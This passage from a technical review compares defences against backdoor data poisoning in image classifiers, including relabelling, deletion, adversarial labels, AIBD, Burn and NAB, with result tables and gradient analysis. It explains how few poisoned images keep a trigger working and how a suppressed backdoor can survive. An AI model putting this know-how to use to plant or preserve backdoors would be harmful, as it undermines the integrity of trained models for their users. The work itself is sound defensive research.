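Another option is a pseudo-label, a class that another model predicts and that training then uses as the label. That model must not have learned the shortcut, or it would predict "airplane" for every stamped image. The nearest-neighbour method in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* learns its representation from images alone, so false labels cannot influence the representation. But if the square makes stamped images resemble one another in that representation, the nearest neighbours of a stamped horse might be other stamped images, nearly all labelled "airplane". Their labels would then agree enough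 for a confidence threshold to accept "airplane" as the horse's label.

Choosing the replacement label at random doesn't require a model. A label drawn at random from all ten classes has a 10% chance of being correct and the same chance of being "airplane" again.

Huo and Wolter's method replaces each label with probabilities over several classes instead of choosing a single class. They first train a network normally and take its predicted probabilities for each image. They then remove the class given by the image's current label and rescale the rest to get what they call a non-target label. The stamped horse is labeled "airplane", so removing that class leaves scores of 6 for horse and 4 for deer, and the new label is 88% horse and 12% deer. The method needs no list of suspects because it relabels every image in the dataset. For the unstamped horse, it removes "horse", which leaves about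 95% deer and 5% airplane.

That would be a terrible label for a horse if training used it in the usual way. But the loss ignores the removed class:

L = −Σ qₖ · log pₖ, summed over all classes k other than the given label

Here q is the new label and p is the network's prediction, both rescaled to leave out the given label. For a horse labeled "horse", the loss trains the network to score "deer" above "airplane" and leaves out the score for "horse". Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 1.49 points. The stamped horse, however, is labeled "airplane", so the loss leaves out that class, and nothing directly lowers the score that the attack depends on.

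This probably explains why correcting the labels did so little on its own. Across six attacks, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 94.43% to 78.31%. More than half of that reduction came from a single clean-label attack, LC, whose ASR fell from 99.97% to 45.89%. The ASR of BadNets fell only from 97.89% to 91.17%. Huo and Wolter therefore add a stage in which the two networks learn from each other on a small set of clean images, which lowered the average ASR to 3.30%. That stage needs trusted data, which AIBD and Burn do not need.

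### Doing without a new label

Semi-supervised training keeps the suspect images but discards their labels. The network learns from the labelled images as usual, and from the unlabelled ones by making its predictions consistent, for example between two altered versions of the same image. DBD works this way. So does ASD, the method from *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, which keeps updating its split of the data into a clean pool and a polluted one. No one has to choose replacement labels in advance, so no suspect image gets a fixed false label.

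The guesses can still be wrong. When Yin and colleagues ran DBD on CIFAR-10, it lowered the ASR to 6.61% or less for five of the six attacks but left Blend at 99.98%. Blend may have survived because the network learned the shortcut from a few poisoned images that kept their labels, and then guessed the target class for the unlabelled ones too. Giving up many correct labels also lowers accuracy. On unpoisoned data, DBD reached 78.53%, compared with 88.28% for ordinary training.

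ABL's gradient ascent on the old label trains the network not to classify a stamped image as an airplane, but doesn't teach it which label to predict instead. The loss on "airplane" also grows without limit as the probability the model gives that label approaches zero. It is about 0.7 at a probability of 50%, 4.6 at 1% and 9.2 at 0.01%. Gradient ascent therefore keeps changing the network long after it has stopped predicting "airplane", whereas training on a new label changes the network little once it predicts that label.

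It is particularly dangerous when there is no backdoor to remove. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) tested defences on models trained with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor, and reported that ABL destroyed 41 of 50 such models. The cause may again be that ABL always selects some suspects, which are nearly all clean when there is no real attack.

Another approach is to use images whose labels are known instead of relabelling the suspects. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the infected model. The defender can then stamp the reconstructed trigger on a clean photograph of a horse, keep the label "horse" and retrain. If the reconstruction resembles the real trigger, this gives the network the same counterexample as a correctly relabelled poisoned image, without the risk of a wrong label. *Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense* (Mu, Niu and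 colleagues, 2022) reports that Neural Cleanse can handle only fixed triggers, so it fails against the Dynamic and WaNet attacks.

Neural Cleanse makes the repair only when its detector reports a backdoor. This is sensible, because Xu and colleagues found that forcing such a conditional repair on a model without a backdoor reduced accuracy by 3.40 points.

Mu and colleagues replace the reconstructed trigger with an adversarial perturbation. They perturb clean images until the infected model misclassifies them, then fine-tune the model on the perturbed images with their original labels. They argue that this works because such images affect an infected model much as triggered images do. If the defender has only the poisoned training set, some of the original labels are false. Mu and colleagues found the defence sufficient when less than 1% of the data was poisoned. At 10%, the attack success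 rate dropped quickly and then rose again, so they had to stop fine-tuning early.

### Comparing the rules on CIFAR-10

Yin and colleagues used their own framework to compare gradient ascent (as in ABL), random labels and adversarial labels as treatments for the suspect samples. The first three numeric columns show clean accuracy (ACC) and the last three show ASR, all in percent.

| Attack | ACC, gradient ascent | ACC, random labels | ACC, adversarial labels | ASR, gradient ascent | ASR, random labels | ASR, adversarial labels |
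|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.82 | 82.36 | 85.34 | 0.72 | 1.84 | 0.28 |
| Blend | 67.69 | 83.32 | 84.91 | 0.69 | 4.22 | 0.73 |
| SIG | 75.58 | 81.63 | 83.90 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| WaNet | 75.00 | 84.32 | 85.39 | 12.51 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Trojan | 84.06 | 84.84 | 85.48 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Dynamic | 83.97 | 82.98 | 84.89 | 2.20 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Average | 78.52 | 83.24 | 84.99 | 2.77 | 1.26 | 0.33 |

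Before any repair, the average ASR was 99.73%. Random labels lowered it by 98.47 points, and adversarial labels lowered it by only another 0.93 points. Moving samples out of the target class therefore seems to account for most of the reduction. A random label for the horse is usually wrong, but it is rarely "airplane", and that is enough to stop the square from predicting the target class.

The counts in the running case make this plausible. If the random labels come from all ten classes, about 492 of the 4,918 poisoned images that AIBD catches get the label "airplane" again. With the 82 it misses, about 574 images have both the square and the target label, or 11.5% of all images with the square. An image with the square is then hardly more likely to be labeled "airplane" than any other image. With adversarial labels, nearly all of the 4,918 leave the target class and the share falls to about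 1.6%, so the square becomes evidence against "airplane".

This difference could explain why adversarial labels have the lower average ASR, whether or not they are correct. Yin and colleagues do not say whether their random labels could include the target class. Drawing random labels only from the other nine classes would separate the two explanations. BadNets and Blend account for about 90% of the adversarial labels' advantage. For SIG and WaNet, random labels had a lower ASR, but only by a few test images.

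Huo and Wolter's results with non-target labels support the same conclusion. These labels contain a good deal of information about the true class but barely weakened most attacks, apparently because the loss never penalises the target class. When Huo and Wolter trained on the predicted probabilities for all classes, including the given label, the representations of the poisoned images did not move closer to those of their true classes.

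Better labels matter more for accuracy. Accuracy is higher with adversarial labels than with random ones under all six attacks, by 0.64 to 2.98 points and by 1.75 on average. Random labels lower average accuracy by 3.57 points from the infected models' 86.81%, and adversarial labels lower it by 1.83. The gain must come mostly from the poisoned images, which are useful training examples when their new labels are correct. It can't come from the clean images flagged by mistake, because adversarial labels are almost always wrong for them, while random labels are occasionally right.

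Gradient ascent had the worst averages, but its average ASR was high mainly because of WaNet. On the other five attacks, its ASR averaged 0.82%, below the 1.46% for random labels. Its accuracy was much less stable and fell to 67.69% against Blend.

The comparison leaves out deletion and, more importantly, the true labels. A run with all the correct labels would show how much the wrong adversarial labels lower accuracy. The table also gives only one value for each attack and rule, with no spread over repeated runs. The gap of about 98 points between no repair and random labels is far too large to be due to chance, but a one-point gap in accuracy for a single attack might be due to chance.

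### Where perturbed clean images go

Every search flags some clean images by mistake, so the adversarial labels of clean images matter. Su and colleagues found that these labels are evenly spread over the classes in an infected model, but Mu and colleagues found that they are concentrated in the target class. Mu and colleagues perturbed 10,000 images sampled from CIFAR-10, and the infected model classified more than 40% of them as the target class, whichever of the ten classes was the target. In a model without a backdoor, they found that the labels were evenly spread.

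Mu and colleagues' 40% is the share of clean images that move from their true class to the target class. It is unrelated to the 40% that Yin and colleagues report, which is the share of poisoned images that move from the target class to their true class.

*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports the same concentration and extends Progressive Backdoor Erasing, an earlier defence that uses the connection between perturbed and triggered images. Several researchers worked on both studies, so the 2024 result isn't an independent replication.

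The explanations from Yin and colleagues and from Mu and colleagues can both be true of the same network, even though in the first the perturbation avoids the backdoor neurons and in the second it activates them. For a stamped horse labeled "airplane", PGD lowers the airplane score, and suppressing the backdoor neurons is a good way to do that. For a clean horse, PGD lowers the horse score relative to the others, and activating those neurons helps because they strongly raise the airplane score.

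The type of attack is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement about clean images. Su et al. and Mu et al. both tested BadNets, Blend and Dynamic, and each group says its result holds regardless of the attack.

The size of the perturbation is a better candidate. Burn looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, whereas Mu and colleagues maximise the loss within a fixed distance of the original image, so their perturbation can continue after crossing the first boundary. In the three-class example, the unstamped horse starts with scores of 6 for horse, 4 for deer and 1 for airplane. Suppose each step lowers the horse score by 1 and raises the airplane score by 0.8, because it produces something slightly like the square. After three steps the scores are 3 for horse, 4 for deer and 3.4 for airplane, so an attack that stops at the first change returns "deer". After four steps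 airplane leads with 4.2, and after eight it is far ahead with 7.4.

The distances are at least consistent with this. Su and colleagues measured an average boundary distance of 0.571 for clean CIFAR-10 images. A limit of 8/255 per pixel, a common choice in research on adversarial examples, allows a total distance of about 1.74 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attack that used the full limit would move an image about three times as far as Burn needs to. If size is the explanation, AIBD's labels for clean images should be closer to Burn's pattern, because AIBD also stops when the prediction changes.

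The networks also differed, with Su and colleagues using a Pre-Activation ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and Mu and colleagues using a WideResNet for BadNets, Blend and SIG. To find out which difference matters, one could run a single attack on one infected model and record each clean image's label both when the prediction first changes and at the full distance.

The answer determines which false labels a defender gives the clean suspects. If the 608 or so clean images that AIBD flags in the running case behave like Mu and colleagues' images, more than 240 of them would be labeled "airplane". If the replacement labels are evenly spread, about 60 would be. These images would teach the network that some horses and ships are airplanes, but they would not strengthen the link between the trigger and the target class, because they don't contain the square.

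False labels can be spread evenly across classes without being random. If equal numbers of perturbed cats and dogs were relabeled, with every cat becoming a dog and every dog a cat, the two classes would receive the same number of false labels, even though each image had gone to the other class it most resembles.

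## Retraining on the corrected data

A new label has no effect until the network trains on it. AIBD retrains on the whole corrected dataset, while Burn fine-tunes on a few percent of it. In both cases, training on a relabelled image moves the weights in the opposite direction from before.

### What one relabelled image does

For the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the score zₖ of class k is

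∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

where pₖ is the probability the network gives the class, and yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Training moves each score against its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the score and a positive one lowers it. While a stamped horse has the label "airplane", the gradient for the airplane score is p − 1, which is negative. Under any other label it is p, which is positive.

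The stamped horse in the three-class example had scores of 11 for airplane, 6 for horse and 4 for deer. Its gradients under three possible labels are:

| Label | Airplane | Horse | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | −0.008 | +0.007 | +0.001 |
| horse | +0.992 | −0.993 | +0.001 |
| deer | +0.992 | +0.007 | −0.999 |

Training on the image with its false label, "airplane", hardly changes the infected model, because the model already predicts that label with near certainty. Training with a new label lowers the airplane score about 130 times as strongly as the old label raised it. The airplane column is the same for "horse" and "deer", so at this first step a wrong new label weakens the shortcut as much as the correct one.

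In the last layer, the gradient for a class's weights is this number multiplied by the image's representation. Each relabelled image therefore subtracts a little of its representation from the airplane weights. A stamped horse and a stamped ship have little in common except the square, so over many images the reductions add up mainly in the weights on activations that detect the square. Clean airplane images help preserve the other airplane weights, because their gradient grows when their airplane score falls. They don't contain the square, so they don't restore its link to the airplane class.

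In *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, Wang, Karami and colleagues use a linear model to explain why that link is so strong. Let x be a horse image, Δ the trigger added to it, and wₜ and wₛ the weights for airplane and horse. Suppose the model classifies every training image by a margin of at least τ, and would also classify the unstamped horse correctly by that margin. Then:

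- (wₜ − wₛ)·(x + Δ) ≥ τ, because the stamped horse has the label "airplane"
- (wₛ − wₜ)·x ≥ τ, because the unstamped horse is a horse
- (wₜ − wₛ)·Δ ≥ 2τ, by adding the two

The trigger must favour airplane by at least twice the margin, since it has to cancel the evidence for the horse and then win.

Applying the same algebra to the corrected label gives an upper limit instead:

(wₜ − wₛ)·Δ ≤ (wₛ − wₜ)·x − τ

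In the example, the unstamped horse image's horse score is 5 higher than its airplane score. With a margin of 1, the square could still add up to 4 to the airplane score without changing the answer. Relabelling therefore requires the trigger's effect to become smaller than the evidence in the image, but not to disappear. Deleting the image puts no upper limit on the trigger's effect.

### Deletion and relabelling by the numbers

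At its average detection rates, AIBD would catch 4,918 of the 5,000 poisoned images in the running case and miss 82. How the defender handles the 4,918 detected images determines what the retrained model learns about the square from the remaining data.

| Treatment of the 4,918 | Images with the square | Of these, labelled "airplane" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% |
| Deletion | 82 | 82 | 100% |
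| Random labels | 5,000 | 574 | 11.5% |
| Adversarial labels | 5,000 | 82 | 1.6% |

Deletion makes the trigger rarer but leaves it a perfect predictor of the target class. The gradient shows why the share matters. Suppose the network could see only whether the square is present, and gave airplane the probability p whenever it was. With adversarial labels, the pushes in the two directions would cancel when

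4,918 · p = 82 · (1 − p)

which gives p = 1.6%, the share in the table. After deletion the left side is zero, so the 82 images push p towards 1 without opposition.

So few images can still plant a backdoor. Besides the 50 or 100 that Li and colleagues give for Trojan and Dynamic, Wang and colleagues cite 50 as enough for an ASR above 90% on CIFAR-10. They also tested the question directly. They poisoned 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with BadNets, and their nearest-neighbour filter removed all but 3.2% of them, or 32 images. They then trained a new classifier on each version of the data:

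| Treatment | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 94.19% |
| Filtering | 68.9% | 91.94% |
| Relabelling | 79.8% | 94.06% |
| Filtering and relabelling | 4.2% | 92.37% |

Thirty-two missed images kept the attack working on more than two thirds of the test images. Relabelling without filtering did even worse, probably because the method relabels only suspects whose neighbours agree more strongly than those of 80% of the accepted images. If agreement is similar among the poisoned images, only about 200 of the 1,000 would get a new label. Relabelling alone would then leave about 80% of the triggered images with the target label. Adding filtering, which discards the uncertain suspects, would reduce that to about 14% of the triggered images that remain.

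*Corrective Machine Unlearning*, by Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, reports a similar failure of deletion. When 1% of the training data was manipulated, deleting 80% of the manipulated samples and retraining from scratch on the remaining data did not remove the harm. On CIFAR-10, that leaves 100 manipulated images in the training set. Research on removing private data, where the list of samples to remove is complete, uses retraining without the deleted data as its standard of success. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that retraining is no longer the standard when unknown manipulated samples may remain.

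Deleting suspect samples can work if the search for them is good enough. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from at least one test image that the attack has affected and estimates which training samples were responsible. Removing those samples and retraining eliminated several kinds of poisoning on several datasets. However, a defender who has never seen the trigger in use has no such image.

### Where the count fails

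One experiment seems to contradict the table of shares. Li and colleagues isolated 20% of a CIFAR-10 set in which 10% of the images were poisoned with BadNets, then compared ways of handling the 10,000 isolated images. The infected model had an ASR of 100%.

| Treatment of the isolated images | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, retrain from scratch | 11.21% | 86.02% |
| Delete, fine-tune all layers | 99.12% | 83.64% |
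| Relabel with a model trained on the rest | 21.26% | 84.38% |
| Shuffle the labels | 30.23% | 83.76% |
| Uniform random labels | 75.12% | 83.47% |

Deletion followed by training from scratch did better than every form of relabelling, but deletion followed by fine-tuning the infected model achieved almost nothing. This fits the gradient argument, because without the isolated images little in the data counteracts the shortcut the model has already learned. Li and colleagues mention training from scratch only for the deletion run and for the model that supplies the predicted labels. If the relabelling runs continued from the infected weights, the fair comparison is with deletion and fine-tuning, at 99.12%, and relabelling did better. If the relabelling runs also started from scratch, deletion was better in this test.

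The poor result for random labels needs another explanation. Only about 10% of the stamped images should have had the label "airplane", far too few to make the square a good predictor, but a classifier outputs the class that scores highest, however small its lead. The running case has about 556 stamped horses, and a search like AIBD's would miss about nine, which would keep the label "airplane". Random labels would assign about 55 of the others to each class, so "airplane" would have 64 and every other class 55. A network that had learned to treat stamped horses as a separate group would match the most training labels by classifying all of them as "airplane".

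Adversarial labels avoid this problem. If 40% of them are correct, about 219 of the stamped horses have the label "horse" and only nine have "airplane". Even if all the other wrong labels were "deer", "airplane" could not be the most common label. This is a reason to prefer adversarial labels to random ones, and the overall share of correct labels doesn't reflect it.

The explanation is incomplete. Yin and colleagues also tried random labels against BadNets and measured an ASR of only 1.84%, perhaps because they retrained too briefly for the network to learn stamped images as a separate group. The 82 missed images may also contribute less to the backdoor than 82 poisoned images chosen at random, because AIBD misses the ones that change class after few steps, and the trigger probably affects those images least.

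### AIBD retrains on everything

AIBD keeps all 50,000 images. In the running example, with q = 10%, the training set has 45,000 images with their given labels and 5,000 with adversarial labels, and the same loss applies to both groups.

AIBD's retraining most likely continues from the infected model's weights, though Yin and colleagues don't say outright whether it starts from scratch. They write that retraining purifies the infected model, and they blame the loss of accuracy at high q on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it had already learned. In their plots, accuracy was between about 76% and 86% during the first five epochs of retraining, and the infected models had finished at about 87%. A network with random starting weights would be unlikely to get so close so soon. However, their algorithm uses different symbols for the infected model and the model it trains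 afterwards, which suggests a new network.

If so, the shortcut is at full strength when retraining begins. The relabelled images have gradients close to 1 on the airplane score, while the missed ones have gradients close to zero because the model already predicts their labels. The first updates would therefore weaken the shortcut with almost no opposing gradient from the missed images. That opposing gradient would grow only as the model stopped predicting "airplane" for them.

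The search for q trains once for each value it tries, so lowering q from 20% to 10% takes six attempts, or 30 epochs at five epochs each. The algorithm has no step that resets the weights between attempts. If the weights carry over, the final model has already trained on the thousands of false labels that the higher values of q gave to clean images.

### Burn fine-tunes on a small selection

Burn certainly starts from the infected weights. After a first stage on the 250 relabelled images alone, Su and colleagues run each of the 20 rounds for five epochs, using the Adam optimiser at a low learning rate of 0.00005. In the running case, the training set grows as follows:

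| Round | Relabelled images | Trusted images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 375 | 1,875 |
| 20 | 500 | 2,500 |

One image in six is relabelled throughout. The 20 rounds process about 229,000 images, counting repeats, which is less than five passes through the full dataset. Su and colleagues assume that an attacker needs some minimum poisoning rate to succeed, so a 1% selection should contain enough poisoned samples to work with.

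The first stage has no clean images to balance it. If all 250 images have the square and none is labeled "airplane", every update lowers the airplane score, and part of that reduction may carry over to real airplanes. Training on the trusted images in the later rounds has to reverse any such reduction.

Taking the trusted images from the bottom of the ranking should exclude most poisoned images, because the bottom contains the images nearest the boundary and poisoned images tend to lie far from it. A random selection of 2,500 images would contain about 250 poisoned ones still labelled "airplane". The fine-tuning set would also include at most 500 relabelled images, so about a third of its triggered images would support the attack.

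The drawback is that the trusted set favors images near the boundary, which the model is least sure about. A cat that looks like a dog is more likely to enter the set than an ordinary cat. Accidentally mislabelled images might also lie near the boundary, and Burn would train on their wrong labels. The selection rule doesn't balance the classes either, so easily confused classes may fill much of the set while airplanes, which the first stage may have damaged, are scarce. A poisoned image on which the trigger works badly could also count as trusted.

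Su and colleagues don't compare this choice with a random or class-balanced one, but they varied the size of the trusted set. Against BadNets on CIFAR-100, doubling it raised accuracy from 64.42% to 66.55% and lowered the ASR from 2.52% to 1.80%. Halving it reduced accuracy to 61.86% and raised the ASR to 5.78%. Images near the boundary therefore help, at least in these quantities, and Burn's default set is smaller than the best one tested. Su and colleagues call the default conservative because a defender may not have the complete dataset.

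### Thirty relabelled images

Burn can leave most poisoned images out of the fine-tuning because a few relabelled ones have a large effect. To measure this effect, Su and colleagues fine-tuned infected CIFAR-100 models for one iteration on different numbers of poisoned images with restored labels. The ASR fell roughly exponentially as the number of images rose. About 30 images, or 0.6% of the 5,000 poisoned at the default rate of 10%, were enough to neutralise BadNets and Blend.

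Li and colleagues had much less success with more images. They isolated 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, and at their standard setting all 500 were BadNets samples. Giving these images random labels left the ASR at 99.92%, and using labels predicted by another model left it at 100%. The other 4,500 poisoned images were still in the training data, so at least 90% of the images with the trigger still had the attacker's label. Su and colleagues' fine-tuning data contained no such images.

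The figure of 30 images therefore applies only when the defender keeps the remaining poisoned images out of the training set. It wouldn't apply to AIBD, which trains on the whole dataset. A model repaired with 30 images could also relearn the shortcut if someone later trained it on the original dataset.

The result may not extend to other triggers either. BadNets and Blend add the same pattern to every image, so the effects of 30 relabelled images accumulate on the same detector. Dynamic generates a different pattern for each image, and 30 examples may not cover enough of them. The experiment also reportedly restored the images' correct labels, which would be better than the adversarial labels that Burn has in practice. A defender must first find 30 poisoned images. Burn's opening selection of 250 would probably contain that many at a 10% poisoning rate, but the clean images selected with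 them would also get new labels, nearly all wrong.

### A second backdoor that suppresses the first

Non-adversarial Backdoor (NAB) relabels some of the poisoned images and deliberately leaves the rest in the training data. In *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023) add a second pattern, which they call a stamp, to the relabelled images. The stamp is a black patch of two by two pixels in the upper left corner.

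In the running example, the defender flags 5% of the dataset, or 2,500 images, and uses a separate model to estimate each one's true class. If the estimate differs from the given label, the defender replaces the label with the estimate and adds the black patch to the image. The other flagged images stay unchanged. The defender then trains a network on the whole dataset in the usual way, and adds the black patch to every input when the network is in use.

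If all 2,500 flagged images are poisoned and the estimates are correct, the training data contain two consistent rules. The 2,500 images with only the white square are labeled "airplane", while the 2,500 with both the white square and the black patch are labeled with their true class. Without the patch, these groups would contradict each other, and half the images with the square would still have the target label. The patch lets the network learn both rules, so the defender doesn't need to find every poisoned image.

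The defender must flag enough of the poisoned images. Against the Dynamic attack with 10% poison, flagging 5% of the dataset reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.46%, but flagging 1% reduced it only to 53.71%. With 20% poison, flagging 1% left the ASR at 82.17%. Liu and colleagues found that even random new labels are enough for the patch to block the attack. Better labels help preserve accuracy when some flagged images are clean, and they determine which class the network predicts for triggered images instead of "airplane". On average, the patched network classified 72.95% of triggered test images correctly.

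NAB leaves the attacker's rule in the network by design. Liu and colleagues write that their defence suppresses the original backdoor but does not mitigate it. Their maps of pixel influence show that the black patch strongly affects the prediction when the trigger is present and affects it much less when the trigger is absent.

They also use the surviving backdoor as a detector. The network classifies each input with and without the patch, and the system rejects the input if the answers differ. This rejected 94.37% of triggered test images and 3.39% of clean ones, averaged over five attacks. The check works because the network still tends to assign a triggered image to the target class when the patch is absent.

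A network can therefore have an attack success rate (ASR) near zero and still contain a fully working backdoor. NAB's average ASR across the same five attacks was 0.52%, but only when every input carried the patch. Anyone who copied the network's weights without the step that stamps the patch onto each input would be running an infected model.

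## Checking attack success and accuracy

NAB blocks the trigger only while every input carries NAB's patch, whereas AIBD and Burn are meant to repair the weights. Their published evidence is mainly two measurements on test images, the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (ACC).

### AIBD against six attacks

Yin and colleagues tested AIBD at a 10% poisoning rate, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small WideResNet on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. They compared it with ABL, DBD and two other defences, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD). NAD fine-tunes the infected model on a small set of clean images, guided by a teacher network. CBD trains one model to capture the backdoor and a second to avoid what the first has learned.

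On CIFAR-10, the infected models had an average ASR of 99.73%. The defences reduced it to these values, in percent:

| Attack | ABL | NAD | DBD | CBD | AIBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 6.94 | 1.68 | 0.80 | 4.29 | 0.28 |
| Blend | 5.88 | 0.81 | 99.98 | 64.53 | 0.73 |
| SIG | 3.90 | 1.20 | 0.44 | 83.31 | 0.33 |
| WaNet | 17.19 | 1.77 | 6.61 | 3.14 | 0.28 |
| Trojan | 1.38 | 3.59 | 2.24 | 10.88 | 0.11 |
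| Dynamic | 13.10 | 11.68 | 0.86 | 30.63 | 0.23 |
| Average | 8.07 | 3.46 | 18.49 | 32.80 | 0.33 |

AIBD had the lowest ASR against every attack. Across the six rows, CBD averages 32.80%, not the published 64.53%, which repeats its result for Blend. CBD still comes last, but by a much smaller margin.

The accuracy averages need a correction too:

| Training data | No defence | ABL | NAD | DBD | CBD | AIBD |
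|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 88.28 | 66.84 | 86.21 | 78.53 | 79.86 | 87.26 |
| BadNets | 87.18 | 82.68 | 81.81 | 82.94 | 84.01 | 85.34 |
| Blend | 87.04 | 78.83 | 83.23 | 70.91 | 82.74 | 84.91 |
| SIG | 85.75 | 81.43 | 83.18 | 83.52 | 80.34 | 83.90 |
| WaNet | 86.35 | 79.22 | 82.71 | 84.26 | 85.13 | 85.39 |
| Trojan | 87.48 | 80.95 | 84.57 | 81.22 | 80.73 | 85.48 |
| Dynamic | 87.08 | 82.60 | 83.28 | 83.42 | 84.13 | 84.89 |
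| Average, six attacks | 86.81 | 80.95 | 83.13 | 81.05 | 82.85 | 84.99 |
| Average as published | 87.02 | 78.93 | 83.57 | 80.69 | 82.42 | 85.31 |

The published accuracy averages include the result on unpoisoned data, while the attack success rate averages cover only the six attacks. This makes ABL look worse, because its accuracy was lowest on unpoisoned data. Over the six attacks alone, AIBD's accuracy lead over ABL shrinks from 6.4 points to 4.0. AIBD's accuracy is 1.8 points lower than that of the infected models.

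On GTSRB, AIBD lowered the average ASR from 99.62% to 0.08%, and to zero for BadNets, SIG and WaNet. Average accuracy over the six attacks fell only slightly, from 95.85% to 95.69%. Other defenses came closer to AIBD on this dataset. CBD averaged an ASR of 1.78% with an accuracy of 95.28%, and ABL, NAD and CBD had a lower ASR than AIBD against Trojan. NAD's average ASR was only 0.50%, but its accuracy fell by more than ten points.

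AIBD's models were slightly more accurate than the undefended ones in three of the seven GTSRB runs, including the one without poisoning. False labels are unlikely to have helped, so differences of about 0.2 points probably come from variation between runs or from the extra training.

### How much the comparison depends on the set-up

Image classifiers usually train with data augmentation, which shows the network randomly shifted or mirrored copies of each image. Yin and colleagues left it out because it would weaken the backdoors. This probably explains why their unpoisoned ResNet-18 reached only 88.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhao and Wressnegger used the same network, dataset and poisoning rate, and their undefended models averaged 93.73%, which a ResNet-18 rarely reaches without augmentation. Their attacks still had an average attack success rate of 99.99%.

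AIBD's results come from a weaker training procedure than developers would probably use, because it leaves out augmentation. Augmentation might also change how many PGD steps clean and poisoned images need, and AIBD's search relies on those step counts.

Both groups ran ABL, DBD and CBD against five of the same attacks on CIFAR-10. In each cell below, the first ASR comes from Yin and colleagues and the second from Zhao and Wressnegger, who call the Dynamic attack IAB.

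| Attack | ABL | DBD | CBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 6.94 / 0.37 | 0.80 / 14.65 | 4.29 / 1.48 |
| Blend | 5.88 / 6.59 | 99.98 / 99.91 | 64.53 / 5.77 |
| WaNet | 17.19 / 55.81 | 6.61 / 15.27 | 3.14 / 32.73 |
| Trojan | 1.38 / 1.24 | 2.24 / 99.99 | 10.88 / 1.92 |
| Dynamic | 13.10 / 6.32 | 0.86 / 83.23 | 30.63 / 69.10 |

DBD almost eliminated the Trojan attack in one study and had no effect on it in the other. Because results can differ this much between studies, AIBD's lead over a particular defence may not hold under another set-up, and AIBD's own ASR might also change.

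### Burn's published figures

Su and colleagues tested Burn against seven attacks at a 10% poisoning rate, using a Pre-Activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a Pre-Activation ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They report that Burn consistently reduces the attack success rate to low levels while preserving accuracy. The main paper shows these results only for CIFAR-100, in radar plots without numbers. The results for the other two datasets are in a supplement.

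The paper gives attack success rate and accuracy figures only for BadNets on CIFAR-100, where they are 2.52% and 64.42% at the default settings. It gives no number for the infected model's accuracy, so even in this case it is unclear how much the repair lowers accuracy.

Results on BadNets are also weak evidence about other triggers. In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) tested a different repair that removes the trigger's direction from a model's representations. It worked mainly on BadNets. On CIFAR-10, attack success after the repair was still 88.8% for Blend and 94.1% for SIG.

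The paper names six rival defenses, including NAD and Fine-Pruning, that were each given clean images amounting to about 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Burn was given no images known to be clean, which makes a good result more impressive. But Burn could use the whole poisoned dataset, with thousands of examples of the trigger, whereas these rivals are designed to repair a trained model with a few clean images. Su and colleagues didn't compare Burn with ABL, DBD or AIBD, which also work from the poisoned dataset.

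### What a model without a backdoor would do

An ASR of zero is not the right target on CIFAR-10. Even a model that has never seen the trigger misclassifies some images, and some of those mistakes happen to land in the target class. If a model with C classes and accuracy A spreads its mistakes evenly, the share of images from other classes that it assigns to the target class is

(1 − A) / (C − 1)

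An accuracy of 88.28% on CIFAR-10 gives 11.72% / 9, or 1.30%. The same calculation for the repaired models gives:

| Repaired model | ACC | Expected without a trigger effect | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD, CIFAR-10 | 84.99% | 1.67% | 0.33% |
| AIBD, GTSRB | 95.69% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| HARVEY, CIFAR-10 | 93.48% | 0.72% | 0.76% |
| Burn, CIFAR-100, BadNets | 64.42% | 0.36% | 2.52% |

(The HARVEY figures are averages of its six ResNet-18 rows, because the published averages differ slightly from them.)

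HARVEY deletes its suspects, and its ASR is about what ordinary mistakes would produce. With AIBD on CIFAR-10, the repaired model assigned about 30 of 9,000 triggered test images to the target class, a fifth of the roughly 150 expected from ordinary mistakes. This very low ASR suggests that the model still detects the trigger square but has learned to lower the target class's score in response. AIBD's training data would teach that response, because nearly all the triggered images have other labels.

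Burn's ASR is seven times the expected rate. This means that about 249 of CIFAR-100's 9,900 test images from other classes are classified as the target class, instead of the expected 36, so the trigger probably still causes some of these errors.

These comparisons are rough because mistakes are never spread evenly and a trigger can cause errors by covering part of the image. The proper baseline is the result of a model trained on clean data and tested on the same triggered images. Yin and colleagues list an ASR of 0.00% for all unpoisoned models, including ABL's, which misclassified a third of CIFAR-10. The formula gives 3.7% for that model, so these zeros probably mean only that nobody had planted a backdoor.

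*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) shows why the baseline matters. The study reconstructed a SIG trigger from an infected version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The reconstructed pattern made the infected model answer "television" every time, which looked like the attacker's target, but the clean model also answered "television". The real target was "banana", which the researchers found only by comparing the two models' scores.

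### An independent test of AIBD

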